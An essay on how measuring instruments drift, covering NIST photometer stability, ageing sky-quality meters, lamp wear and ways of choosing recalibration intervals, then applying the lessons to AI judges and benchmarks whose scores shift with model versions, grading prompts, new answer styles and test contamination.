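NIST's photometers have a temperature sensor near the filter, which staff use to convert every reading to its value at 25 °C. They derived the correction with a filament lamp, and Cromer and colleagues warn that it would differ for light with another spectrum. Very bright light also heats the photometer during the measurement. *Characterization of photometers for high illuminance levels*, which covers levels up to 200,000 lux, reports that the resulting changes in filters matter especially for coloured light with a narrow spectrum. A thermostat inside the instrument reduces the error but does not remove it.

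### What NIST's photometers did in fifteen years

NIST has tracked its eight standard photometers since 1991 under favourable conditions. They stay in a laboratory, and for five of them the staff chose the filters from 24 candidates after rejecting any with scratches, bubbles or uneven transmission.

By December 1994, three years after the first calibration, the average responsivity of the group of photometers had fallen by about 0.5%. Photometers 3 to 8 had lost about 0.11% a year. Photometers 1 and 2 had lost 0.6% and 1.25% in total, and Cromer and colleagues found that a film had formed on the outside of their filters. After the filters were wiped gently with dry lens tissue, the two photometers read 0.3% and 0.6% above their original values, perhaps because some film was already there in 1991. Cleaning did not return the instruments to their earlier state, so they needed a new calibration.

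Zong and colleagues extend the record to 2006. They give the average drift as 0.05%, apparently per year, and the largest as 0.15% in a year. Photometers 1, 2 and 3, whose filters came from different manufacturers than the rest, drifted the most. In 2004 photometer 5 lost a significant part of its responsivity, and the staff found a cloudy deposit of unknown composition on its filter. This time cleaning made no difference. Either the deposit was not the cause, or the surface beneath it was already permanently damaged in the way SCHOTT describes.

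The two NIST accounts are not fully consistent. Zong and colleagues write that only photometer 5's filter was cleaned between 1991 and 2006, but Cromer and colleagues describe wiping two others. Photometer 2 also lost 1.2% between late 1992 and late 1994, well above the published maximum of 0.15% a year. That maximum may describe the group as a whole or leave out the effect of the film.

The scale behind the record also had an uncertainty of 0.39%, so some of the small yearly changes may come from the scale rather than the photometers. In 2006 the staff cleaned the filters and the laboratory readjusted the scale. Zong and colleagues leave that year's shift out of their maximum. Making one change at a time and measuring in between would show the effect of each.

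Even with these doubts, the photometers were very stable. Ohno and Navarro (1998), in *New Photometric Calibration Programs at the National Institute of Standards and Technology*, reported that the photometers changed by less than 0.1% a year, which roughly agrees with the longer record. Other instruments are not always as stable. Zong and colleagues found that a few types of photometer drifted by only about 0.1% a year, but others changed by more than 1%.

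A filter can also stay stable for years and then change abruptly. EURAMET's *Transmittance measurements on V(lambda) filters* (2004) describes a comparison in which five laboratories measured the same filter between 1995 and 2003. The Swedish institute SP, which coordinated the work, measured it before and after each of the others. Four of the laboratories agreed to within 0.1%, while the fifth differed by more than 1%. The filter, which nobody cleaned during those years, had been very stable except for a drop of about 1% in 2002, which partly explains the disagreement. If SP had measured the filter only at the start, the whole difference would have looked like the fifth laboratory's mistake.

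### A change that one reference lamp misses

All these records describe a photometer by one number, its responsivity to light from a filament lamp. That number can stay steady while the instrument gets much worse at measuring other light. Suppose ageing cuts a three-band brightness sensor's response to blue by 20%.

| Band | Weight when new | Weight after ageing | Reddish reference lamp | Bluish source |
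|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Green | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Red | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Reading when new | | | 0.3875 | 0.1350 |
| Reading after ageing | | | 0.3865 | 0.1270 |

The readings are again weighted totals. The reading falls by 0.26% on the reference lamp, which a technician might attribute to a warm room, but by 5.9% on the bluish source.

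Suppose the technician notices the 0.26% drop and turns up the gain until the lamp reads 0.3875 again. This multiplies every reading by 1.0026, so the bluish source now reads 0.1273, which is still 5.7% too low. The sensor now passes its check, and its certificate would show no error on the reference lamp.

A film of dust that dimmed all three bands by 2% would lower both readings by 2%, and resetting the gain on the lamp would correct both. On the lamp alone, a uniform loss of 0.26% gives the same reading as a 20% loss in the blue. A second, bluer lamp would reveal the difference, as would measuring the response at each wavelength, which NIST does every year for its own photometers.

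An anchor set made up mostly of short answers can likewise fail to reveal a change in how a judge grades long ones. Optical laboratories have some guidance in choosing a second reference, because ultraviolet damage and photodiode drift tend to affect short wavelengths first. Evaluators have no comparable rule for predicting which kinds of answer a changed judge will misgrade.

### Sensors that spent years outdoors

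Something very similar to the three-band example has happened to Sky Quality Meters, small light sensors that people mount on roofs to monitor light pollution. They measure brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which a hundredth of a magnitude is a difference of a little under 1%.

*SQM Ageing and Atmospheric Conditions* (2025) compared two meters that had stood outdoors in northern Italy with five that had not aged, using a source with nine coloured LEDs. A six-year-old meter from Padova had lost response at wavelengths below about 470 nm. A meter that had spent ten years in the hills near Asiago had lost response below about 550 nm. The researchers calculated how each meter would read under night skies with different spectra. Depending on the sky, the Padova meter's error ranged from about 1% to 7%, and the Asiago meter's from about 20% to 28%.

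Two new meters stood beside the old one on the roof in Padova, one after the other, for about a month each. The old meter read about 7% low, close to the error calculated for a sky with a lot of artificial light. White LED street lamps have added blue light to such skies, and the old meter had become less sensitive in that part of the spectrum, so the error grew partly because the city had changed its lamps.

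Nobody had measured the spectral response of the old meters when they were new. At that time they agreed with other meters only to within the manufacturer's stated uncertainty of 0.1 magnitude, or about 10%, which is larger than the difference found on the roof. The selective loss of blue is more convincing evidence of ageing, because the five other meters differed from one another by at most about 4% under any of the LEDs.

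The cause seems to be a filter inside the meter that blocks infrared light. *Instrument assessment and atmospheric phenomena in relation to the night sky brightness* (Fiorentin, Cavazzani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the transmittance of a nine-year-old filter of this kind had changed by up to 80% at some wavelengths. The window of the meter's housing, which had been exposed to the weather for just as long, showed no significant ageing. Together, the change in the filter and changes in the spectrum of the sky reduced the meter's output by only about 1% a year.

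Other outdoor instruments have drifted faster. Janson and Slusser (2003), in *Long-term stability of UV multifilter rotating shadowband radiometers*, analysed 39 instruments that measure ultraviolet sunlight in seven narrow bands. Drift averaged 1.2% a year in the 300 nm band and 4.9% a year in the 332 nm band, so a single correction for the whole instrument would have been wrong for most bands.

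### When the reference moves as well

A sky meter's sensitivity drifts while the brightness of the sky is also changing. Bará (2020), in *Direct assessment of the sensitivity drift of SQM sensors installed outdoors*, separates the two by comparing outdoor sensors, before and after exposure, with sensors of the same kind kept out of the weather. This requires keeping a few sensors unexposed.

Researchers without such spares have used twilight instead. Puschnig, Näslund and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting Sky Quality Meter measurements for aging effects using twilight as calibrator*, used readings from clear evenings when the Sun was between 6° and 7° below the horizon. The sky is then at least 25 times brighter than the night skies of the cities they studied, so street lighting hardly affects the readings. They compared the readings with a formula for twilight brightness and looked for a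 trend over several years. The meters appeared to lose about 3% a year in Stockholm, 4% in Potsdam and 5% in Vienna. The apparent loss was greater where sunlight was stronger, as one would expect if sunlight ages the meters.

The method assumes that twilight is equally bright from year to year, but in northern Italy it apparently was not. The air there has become clearer, possibly because many heating systems have switched from diesel to methane, and clearer air scatters less light down to the meter. *SQM Ageing and Atmospheric Conditions* estimates that the clearer air accounts for about a quarter of the twilight trend at Padova and nearly half of it at a site near Asiago. The ageing measured in the laboratory explains at most another quarter of the Padova trend, leaving about half unexplained. Twilight is bluer than a lamplit sky, so a meter that has lost blue response may underread twilight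 by more than the laboratory estimate for night skies suggests.

It is unclear how far this undermines the figures for the other three cities. Puschnig and colleagues checked for changes in the air there and found none that could produce the trends. A slight rise in airborne particles would, if anything, have hidden some of the ageing. Still, it is safer to read their percentages as estimates of the combined change in meter and sky than as rates of the meter's ageing alone.

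Correcting for ageing can reverse the trend in a set of readings. In *Long-Time Trends in Night Sky Brightness and Ageing of SQM Radiometers*, the raw readings from one Italian site suggested that the night sky was darkening by almost 3% a year. After a correction for the supposed ageing, they suggested that it was brightening by about 2% a year, which agreed with estimates of how much outdoor lighting the area had installed. If some of the apparent darkening came from cleaner air, the correction would exaggerate the brightening.

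### Lamps that wear out with use

For most of the history of photometry, laboratories used flames and lamps as references, and these change as they burn. In a filament lamp, tungsten slowly evaporates from the hot wire, making it thinner, and some of the metal may settle on the glass and darken it.

New lamps change fastest, so NIST burns the halogen lamps it sells as standards before calibrating them. Zong and colleagues report that a lamp's brightness can change by 20% during this burn-in, which lasts 120 hours. NIST then issues only lamps that change by less than 0.3% in another 24 hours of continuous burning, and users can assume that the lamps will keep changing at a similar rate. The general advice for the frosted lamps that NIST used to issue is to recalibrate them after 25 hours of use.

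Cromer and colleagues found that standard lamps could change permanently by 0.1% in an hour, about as much as one of NIST's photometers changes in a year. Burning a lamp for longer before a measurement makes it steadier, but uses up some of the hours for which its calibration is valid. Checking a lamp against others also ages every lamp involved.

Unlike a reference lamp, a stored question and answer do not wear out with use. But repeated use can let them leak into a judge's training data.

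Before 1992, NIST maintained the candela with one set of lamps and used a second set, calibrated against the first, for routine work. The resulting scale had an expanded uncertainty of 0.8%, partly because the lamps changed over time. An international decision in 1979 had defined the candela by a fixed amount of radiant power, which allowed laboratories to start from a detector that measures power instead. NIST did so in 1992, and the uncertainty for calibrating a lamp fell to 0.46%. Because photometers age much more slowly in use than lamps do, NIST no longer needed a second set for routine work to protect the primary set from wear.

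The switch contributed about 0.3% to the roughly 0.6% step in NIST's candela mentioned earlier. The other 0.35% came in 1990, when the international revision lowered the accepted melting point of gold from 1,337.58 K to 1,337.33 K. Someone who had a lamp certified in 1989, kept it switched off and sent it back in 1993 could reasonably have concluded from the new figure that the lamp had aged.

Some evidence suggests that these changes brought NIST closer to other laboratories. Its candela differed from the PTB's by 0.9% in 1985 and by 0.2% in 1993. NIST's lumen, the unit for a lamp's total light output, changed more, by about 1.1%, when the laboratory put it on the new basis in 1995. NIST has used the new lumen in its calibrations since 1 January 1996, so certificates from December 1995 and January 1996 can differ by about 1.1% for the same unchanged lamp.

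## How laboratories decide when to recalibrate

Errors can grow unnoticed if an instrument is calibrated too seldom, but calibrating it too often costs money and keeps it out of use. NIST's *Recommended Calibration Interval* (2010) explains that the institute generally sets no interval for other people's instruments. The right interval depends on the accuracy the user needs, any contract or regulatory requirements, the instrument's stability and the conditions it works in.

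The main international guidance comes from OIML and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), an association of the bodies that vouch for laboratories' competence. The current edition, which Cuba's standards office translated as *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022), describes five ways to review a recalibration interval and leaves the choice to the laboratory. It advises against keeping a fixed interval unless a standard or similar document specifies one.

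### Choosing a first interval

A laboratory with a new instrument has no records for it and must estimate how long it will stay accurate enough. ILAC and OIML list fourteen things to consider, including the maker's advice, the expected wear, published data on similar devices and the risk of damage in transit. They also recommend calibrating new equipment more often at first to spot any trend early. For photometers used as standards, Zong and colleagues advise calibrating at least once a year until the laboratory has stability data for that type of photometer.

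NIST's *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019) gives starting intervals for laboratories that check weights and measures. They range from six months for a liquid-in-glass thermometer to ten years for a steel rule. Cast-iron weights also start at six months and stay at that interval until the laboratory has enough data to show that they are stable.

A laboratory can also get its first interval from a control chart, a plot of repeated measurements of the same object over time. NIST sets the interval as the time before a result falls outside the chart's warning limits for no reason that staff can find and correct. Warning limits conventionally lie two standard deviations either side of the average, so about one result in twenty falls outside them by chance. A laboratory that measures the object every week would therefore expect a false alarm within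 about five months. The rule is cautious, but the interval it gives depends partly on how often the laboratory measures the object.

The interval should also reflect how much the instrument contributes to a measurement's uncertainty. NIST asks for a reliability target, which is the share of instruments that should still be within their limits when the next calibration is due. The target is 99% when a standard contributes more than a quarter of the uncertainty, and 95% when it contributes between 1% and 25%. NIST does not accept "as needed" on its own as an interval, nor does it accept a shortage of money or staff as a reason to extend one.

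### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a light meter has to read within 1.0% of the true value, and NIST has just calibrated it with an expanded uncertainty of 0.5%. The owner applies the calibration factor, so the meter starts with no known error. Its readings could still be wrong by 0.5%, which leaves the other 0.5% for drift:

interval = (tolerance − calibration uncertainty) ÷ drift per year

Zong and colleagues report that NIST's own photometers drift by at most 0.15% a year. At that rate, the margin of 0.5% (1.0% − 0.5%) lasts about 3.3 years. Some other photometers drift by more than 1% a year, which would use up the margin in less than six months.

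Small changes in the margin greatly change the recalibration interval. If the tolerance were 0.6%, the same meter with a drift of 0.15% a year would need recalibrating after eight months. If the tolerance stayed at 1.0% but the owner left a known error of 0.3% uncorrected, in the same direction as the drift, the interval would fall from 3.3 years to 16 months.

The calculation can also be done without subtracting the whole uncertainty. Zong and colleagues treat the 0.15% in their budget as a standard uncertainty and combine it with the others by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If this component grew by 0.15% every year, the expanded uncertainty after t years would be √(0.5² + (0.30t)²) per cent, which reaches 1.0% after about 2.9 years. Both methods suggest roughly three years, and the drift figure is too uncertain to justify a more exact estimate.

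Either way, the calculation assumes that the instrument changes steadily. The filter in the European comparison of 1995 to 2003 instead dropped by about 1% in a single step in 2002, which was twice the available margin. Averaged over the eight years, that is about 0.12% a year, which would suggest recalibrating every four years. If the drop came a month after a calibration, the owner would take wrong readings for nearly four years before finding out.

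The *Policy on measurement traceability* (2024) from INAB, Ireland's accreditation body, requires laboratories to recalibrate before any probable change in accuracy that matters for the instrument's use. A laboratory can do this for wear, but it cannot predict accidents such as a dropped instrument. Calibrating more often only shortens the time a faulty instrument stays in use. If a fault is equally likely to occur on any day, that time averages half the interval, which is six months with yearly calibrations and two years with one every four years. A quick daily check could reduce it to about a day, provided the fault affects what the check measures.

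### Check standards

A check standard is a stable object that a laboratory measures regularly to see whether its measuring process has changed between calibrations. It doesn't need a certified value, because the staff compare each reading with earlier readings of the same object. At NIST, for example, a check lamp's reading on three photometers has to be within 0.2% of the running average before the staff measure a customer's lamp.

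Measuring a lamp with three photometers tests the lamp, the photometers and the rest of the bench together. The brightness of a filament lamp varies roughly as the seventh power of the current, according to Zong and colleagues, so a 0.03% error in the current would change the reading by about 0.2%. A badly aligned socket or a dirty filter could have the same effect. If one photometer's reading differs from the other two, that photometer is probably at fault. If all three readings are lower than before, the cause is more likely to be the lamp, its current or its position. NIST's quality system uses two working lamps to validate the three photometers, which helps because two lamps are unlikely to age by the same amount at the same time.

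Comparing each reading with a running average works well for detecting sudden changes but can miss slow ones, because the average moves too. Suppose the average covers the previous ten checks, and each reading is 0.02% lower than the one before. The latest reading will always be 0.11% below the average, which passes NIST's rule. After 50 checks the readings will have fallen by 1%, and the lamp will still pass. Comparing each reading with a fixed starting value as well would reveal the change after about ten checks.

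*Recalibration Intervals for Radiation Detection Instruments* (Pibida, Estes and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector checked against a fixed starting value. Staff at NIST calibrated the germanium detector in 2009 and checked it every month for more than ten years. They allowed its efficiency, the share of gamma rays it registers, to vary by 1.5% either side of the 2009 value. They checked it with two radioactive sources, cobalt-57 and cobalt-60, which weaken at accurately known rates, so the staff could correct for the loss in a way that nobody can for an ageing lamp. Because the two sources emit gamma rays of very different energies, the checks could also reveal a change at only one end of the detector's range. However, the sources used in 2019 differed from those used in 2009, and the strength of the older ones was less certain, so the comparison over the whole decade is a little weaker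 than the one from month to month.

A failed check is a reason to recalibrate. Pibida and colleagues advise users to recalibrate the instrument against a proper reference rather than adjust it to agree with a check source. They also recommend an extra check whenever somebody drops or knocks an instrument. The *General Equipment Table* (2023) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body, lists calibration intervals in years and, separately, checking intervals in months.

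### Five ways to revise an interval

After a few calibrations, a laboratory can use its records to revise its first estimate of the interval. The staircase method uses only the latest result. Under the previous edition of ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), the laboratory lengthens the next interval if the error is within, for example, 80% of the maximum permitted error, and shortens it if the error exceeds the maximum. Under the stricter 2022 edition, any error outside the chosen percentage shortens the interval. With a maximum permitted error of 1.0% and a threshold of 80%, a meter that is 0.9% out would keep its interval under the old rule but get a shorter one under the new rule.

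The staircase takes little effort, but it can make the interval too long. A meter that starts with no error and drifts by 0.15% a year stays within 0.8% for 5.3 years. The staircase would keep lengthening the interval up to that point, past the 3.3 years that leave room for the calibration uncertainty. The laboratory can prevent this by choosing a tighter limit, which ILAC and OIML allow. ILAC and OIML also warn against using the staircase to reach very long intervals, because a single late failure could then force the laboratory to withdraw many results. *Calibration Intervals from Variables Data* describes an early judgement that such simple rules could not control the percentage of instruments still in tolerance at the end of an interval.

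A control chart uses the instrument's whole history. The laboratory plots the results for a few important calibration points against time, works out the average drift and the scatter around it, and calculates how long the instrument will stay within its limits. A small drift can take years to detect. If repeated calibrations of an unchanged meter scatter by 0.2%, two results a year apart cannot show a drift of 0.15%. Five yearly results would give the drift rate to within about 0.06% a year, just enough to distinguish that drift from zero.

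The method works best for simple objects such as a gauge block, a piece of metal of precisely known length. ILAC and OIML called it very difficult for complex instruments in 2007, and in their 2022 edition they added that it does not suit equipment without drift. An instrument that changes only in sudden jumps has no steady rate to calculate.

Counting hours of use makes sense for equipment that wears out in operation. The laboratory fits a timer or keeps a log, and recalibrates when the total reaches a set figure. One of NIST's older frosted lamps, which need recalibrating after 25 hours, would go 50 weeks between calibrations at half an hour a week, but only five weeks at five hours a week. The cost of calibration therefore rises with use. However, the calibration laboratory cannot predict when the equipment will arrive, and users can tamper with the timers. The method fails for anything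 that ages even when nobody uses it, such as the German photodiodes that lost ultraviolet response at the same rate however often the staff used them. ILAC and OIML also rule it out for equipment that deteriorates when people switch it on and off repeatedly, since a timer records only the total hours.

Under the fourth method, checks in service, there is no set date for a full calibration. The user tests a few critical properties at least once a day, with portable equipment or a purpose-built "black box", and sends the instrument away only when it fails. NIST, by contrast, recalibrates its photometers every year even when they pass the lamp check. Checks in service suit instruments far from a laboratory, and sound level meters that come with their own reference source. But an instrument can go wrong in a property that the box doesn't test. For example, an ageing photometer can lose blue response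 unnoticed if the only check is a reddish lamp. The box can change too, so it needs its own calibration interval. ILAC and OIML rate this method and the control chart high for reliability, and the other three methods medium. I think checks in service deserve the high rating only where the box tests the properties likely to change.

The fifth method pools the records of many similar instruments. Pibida and colleagues tried a version of it on radiation detectors at NIST. The data are the number of calibrations and the number in which the instrument was still within tolerance. The program compares the share within tolerance with the reliability target, and changes the interval only if the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

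With a target pass rate of 95% and a confidence level of 95%, a laboratory needs 72 passes out of 72 to lengthen a calibration interval. If the true pass rate were exactly 95%, the chance of 72 passes in a row would be 0.95⁷², or just under 2.5%. The threshold is 2.5% instead of 5% because the interval could be wrong in either direction. A laboratory with one colorimeter, calibrated yearly, would need 72 years to collect that many results. NIST recorded 47 passes out of 47 for one type of personal dosimeter, which was not enough to change the dosimeter's yearly interval.

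A single record can change the recommended recalibration interval. One type of survey meter passed 79 times out of 80, and its interval stayed at one year. With 80 passes, the recommended interval would have been two years. The only failure was one reading at one of ten radiation levels, which Pibida and colleagues suspect was a typing error.

The choice of tolerance matters just as much. With a tolerance of 20%, a second type of survey meter passed only 107 out of 128 times. Under the method's rule, a pass rate that low should have shortened the interval, but the reported recommendation was still one year. With a tolerance of 30%, the meters would have passed 127 times and the recommendation would have been two years. The meters would have been no more accurate, so the longer interval makes sense only if their users can accept errors of up to 30%.

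Pooling also relies on the instruments ageing alike. NIST's eight photometers had the same purpose, but those with filters from other manufacturers drifted more. An interval that suited the group on average would have been too long for those photometers.

### Readings before and after adjustment

All five methods depend on knowing what state the instrument was in when it came back. Technicians call the readings before any adjustment "as found" and those after it "as left". NIST recommends that recalibration reports include both. Suppose a technician resets a meter to zero error every year:

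| Calibration | Error as found | Error as left | Change since the last calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | −0.3% | 0.0% | −0.3% |
| Year 2 | −0.3% | 0.0% | −0.3% |
| Year 3 | −0.9% | 0.0% | −0.9% |

The meter has lost 1.5% in three years, and the yearly loss tripled in the last one. The laboratory has to subtract each as-left error from the next as-found error to find this out. If the technician wrote down only the as-left figures, the record would show no error for three years, and a laboratory using the staircase would lengthen the interval just as the meter was getting worse. Nobody can recover the missing readings, because the adjustment has changed the instrument. An evaluator who rewrites an AI judge's prompt before having the old version regrade the anchor set loses the same kind of information.

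Records can also make an instrument look worse than it is. In some of the 21 recorded failures of NIST's second type of survey meter, staff had adjusted a meter that was still within tolerance and recorded it as out of tolerance. Pibida and colleagues explain that this is why the readings show fewer errors beyond 20% than the pass/fail records do. Recording the as-found reading separately from the decision to adjust avoids this confusion.

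Adjusting an instrument at every calibration can make it less stable. If a meter has not changed, but each calibration has a random error of 0.2%, resetting the meter each time builds that error into its readings until the next calibration. Lianza (2001), in *Colorimeters, Spectrophotometers, and Calibration*, describes a similar case at Sequel Imaging, a manufacturer of colorimeters for computer screens. The company's reference colorimeters hardly varied over three or four years, but seemed to shift when staff compared them with a newly calibrated spectral instrument. The spectral instrument was changing more at each recalibration than the colorimeters were, because of uncertainty in its wavelength scale.

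Lianza, the company's technical director, wrote that its products rarely needed recalibrating. The company still advised customers who charged for their measurements to return the device once a year. It measured each device on arrival, which could reveal an earlier problem, and then adjusted it to the factory standard. The company had an interest in selling this service, but the initial measurement was useful even when the device was fine, because it supported the readings the customer had already taken.

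### What happens to earlier results

When calibration shows that an instrument is out of tolerance, some of its earlier results may be wrong. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires the laboratory to take the instrument out of service and examine the effect of the fault, including, under the 2017 edition, the effect on previous results. Where necessary, the laboratory must notify its customers and recall the work.

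The laboratory first has to estimate when the instrument went out of tolerance. Suppose a meter with a tolerance of 1.0% had no known error two years ago and now reads 1.4% too high. If it drifted steadily, it passed 1.0% after about 17 months, so the results from the last seven months need review. If the laboratory also allows for a calibration uncertainty of 0.5%, the review period grows to about 15 months. If the change was sudden, it could have happened at any time in the two years, and all the results are in doubt unless the laboratory has records of a check standard. A check that passed in March and failed in April would place the change within a few weeks.

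Some results from the doubtful period will not need correcting. If the meter's owner used it to confirm that a workplace had at least 500 lux, a reading of 700 lux still passes comfortably. But a reading of 505 lux becomes 498 after correction, so that workplace should have failed. The laboratory can make this correction only if it knows the size of the meter's error, which is another reason for the technician to take a reading before adjusting the meter.

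## How AI judges and test suites drift in use

When a light meter fails its check, the fault is usually in the filter, the detector or the lamp. An AI evaluation has more parts, and a change in any of them can affect its scores. The judge, the answers it grades or something the test items depend on may have changed. The systems under test may also have become so good that the suite can no longer distinguish between them.

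| What changes | Example | Nearest case in light measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | The provider releases a new version, or an engineer edits the grading prompt | A filter ages |
| The answers | A new chatbot writes more convincing answers | A meter calibrated on a filament lamp measures white LEDs |
| The circumstances of the test items | The answers get into training data, or a software package changes | A reference lamp ages |
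| The ability of the systems tested | Every new system gets almost everything right | The light is too bright for the detector |

Strictly, "drift" means a change in the judge or software package, not a new kind of answer or a more capable system. Any of the four can make this year's scores incomparable with last year's.

### When the judge changes

Most evaluators use a judge that runs on its provider's computers, and providers release new versions every few months. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, measured how much this can matter by having twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference made its decisions. Each model rated a paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and a 3 or a 4 counted as a vote to accept.

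Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, voted to accept 82% of about two dozen sampled papers. Given the same papers and instructions, the next three versions accepted 46%, 54% and 17%, and Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 12%. Running Opus 4.6 or Opus 5.5 again changed the verdict on only one paper, so chance explains very little of the difference. On a random sample of 183 papers, the acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5. Human reviewers gave the original two dozen papers a 3 or a 4 in 31% of their reviews, so by that standard Opus 4.6 was much too lenient and Opus 5.5 too strict.

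Part of the reason is that the newer version finds more to criticise. When Guo had all the reviews rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked the weaknesses against the papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6, so the newer version was not simply inventing faults. Even so, a conference that switched to it and kept its old threshold would have rejected most of the papers it used to accept.

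Other AI judges' scores have shifted in different directions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied the grading of essays, marked out of 1,000, from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Five version changes shifted the scores by 19 to 133 points. Two successive updates of Claude Sonnet shifted them by 45 points in one direction, then 133 in the other. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, likewise reject the common assumption that a newer judge is stricter.

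A newer judge is not always more accurate. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested judges that decide how well a document answers a search query. With one grading prompt, Gemini Flash matched the reference grade exactly about 45% of the time in version 2.5 and about 52% in the 3.x versions. Llama models improved fairly steadily, while Qwen models improved in some versions and got worse in others.

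Editing the grading prompt can also change scores a lot. In one sentence of the prompt, Guo told the reviewer that most submissions are not accepted and that it should neither inflate nor deflate scores. Removing that sentence raised the share of acceptances by 8 to 21 points in the four models tested. Replacing it with a target of giving roughly the top 30% of papers a 3 or a 4 left Opus 5.5 at 12% and raised Opus 4.6 to 92%. An engineer who added that target to make the two versions agree would have widened the gap between them.

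The effect of a prompt therefore depends on the model it is used with. Likewise, in the relevance study, one model update could have quite different effects under two grading prompts. An evaluator who changes the model and the prompt at the same time cannot work out the combined effect by testing each change separately and adding the results.

An AI judge may change even when the user requests a specific dated version, as providers often allow. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model whose identifier stayed the same while one component of its bias on yes-or-no moral questions halved in seven weeks. A related component stayed the same to three decimal places. The researchers found no notice of a change and could not tell what the provider had altered. When they gave Claude models identical prompts two to four weeks apart, 97.5% to 98.8% of the answers agreed,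 but for a GPT model agreement was only 85.6% after a few days. An evaluator therefore needs to know a judge's usual variation before concluding that it has changed.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more dramatic case. The experiment tested how an evaluator influences the preferences of an agent that adapts to it, using a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as the evaluator. It found a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June. The researchers conclude that OpenAI must have silently updated the model, but they infer this from a single experiment, and a change in the software that runs the model could have had the same effect. Downloading an open-weight model and freezing the software around it avoids most of this uncertainty.

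### When the human graders change

Evaluators usually check an AI judge against people, whose standards can also change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six ideas from an AI system and one written by a human. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, but the researchers did not know that one would be repeated.

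The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could easily be due to chance, and the word "drifts" in the title overstates this result. The study is more convincing about how much one person's ratings vary. A person's two ratings had to differ by more than about 4.4 points to show with confidence that their opinion had changed.

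Between the two rounds of ratings, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI judge to the first and used it to pick the ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 higher than the earlier ones, but the idea repeated unchanged in both rounds gained 0.44. Without that repeated idea, the full 0.29 would have looked like an improvement. Relative to the repeated idea, the new ones did slightly worse, with a difference of −0.16. The confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the tuning may still have helped a little.

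The same problem arises when an evaluator rechecks a judge by asking people to grade a new batch of answers. If the judge and the people agree less than they did last year, either could have changed. Having the people regrade a few of last year's answers would help show which.

### When the answers change

An AI judge can become less accurate without changing when it has to grade something new, much as the old sky meter in Padova became less accurate when the city changed its street lamps.

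Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this on fine-tuned judges, models with extra training on graded examples. They had a group of older models and a group of newer ones attempt olympiad-style maths problems with known answers, twenty times each. The older models answered correctly 17% to 26% of the time, and the newer ones 42% to 50%. The researchers then paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model and asked the judge to pick the better one. A judgement counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

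These are the results for the largest judge, based on a Mistral model, on problems that it had not seen in training:

| Training of the judge | Answers from older models | Answers from newer models |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on older models' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Trained on newer models' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The judge trained on older answers lost 6.2 points when grading newer ones. The untrained judge lost 2.7 points, so the newer answers are probably harder for any judge, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are less obvious. The mismatch between the older answers the trained judge learned from and the newer ones it graded would then account for about half of its drop.

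Retraining on newer answers restored the judge's accuracy but lowered its accuracy on older answers by about three points. The LED reference spectrum involves a similar trade-off. An evaluator who wants to compare this year's chatbot with one from two years ago needs a judge that is accurate on both.

Singh and colleagues trained three judges by three methods, and all nine resulting judges did worse on the newer models' answers to the maths problems, by between 0.9 and 6.2 points. The size of the drop depends on the subject. On multiple-choice questions from fourteen fields, the judge in the table lost only 1.0 point. The newer models were also stronger, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a new style of answer from that of better answers, though in practice evaluators usually face both at once.

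A check on one kind of answer can miss a judge's weakness on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on several benchmarks. One of these, MT-Bench, consists of pairs of chatbot answers with experts' preferences between them. Leaving out ties, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the experts 84.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.9%, so the two judges look interchangeable. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, Llama scored 66.4% and Gemini 96.4%. If someone validated Llama on chatbot conversations and later used it to grade difficult maths, the original check would not reveal this weakness, just as measuring a reddish lamp reveals little about a filter that has lost its response to blue.

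Tools that detect AI writing have the same problem, because a detector tuned to one model's style may miss text from the next. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examines this across 23 model versions.

### When the test items age

A test item can become easier, impossible or wrong over the years even if its file never changes. The best-known reason is contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. For example, a developer may collect training text from web pages where people discuss a published benchmark's solutions. A model trained on those pages can score higher without being better at the task.

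Exposure to the questions alone can affect a judge's measured accuracy. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the judge trained on newer answers was right on 81.3% of pairs when it had seen the problem in training and 71.1% when it had not, though the answers were new in both cases. A check that reused training problems would have overstated the judge's accuracy on new problems by about ten points. Evaluators rarely know what data commercial models were trained on. Keller and colleagues list among their open questions how to measure the overlap between training and test data, and whether publishing a benchmark helps or limits later testing.

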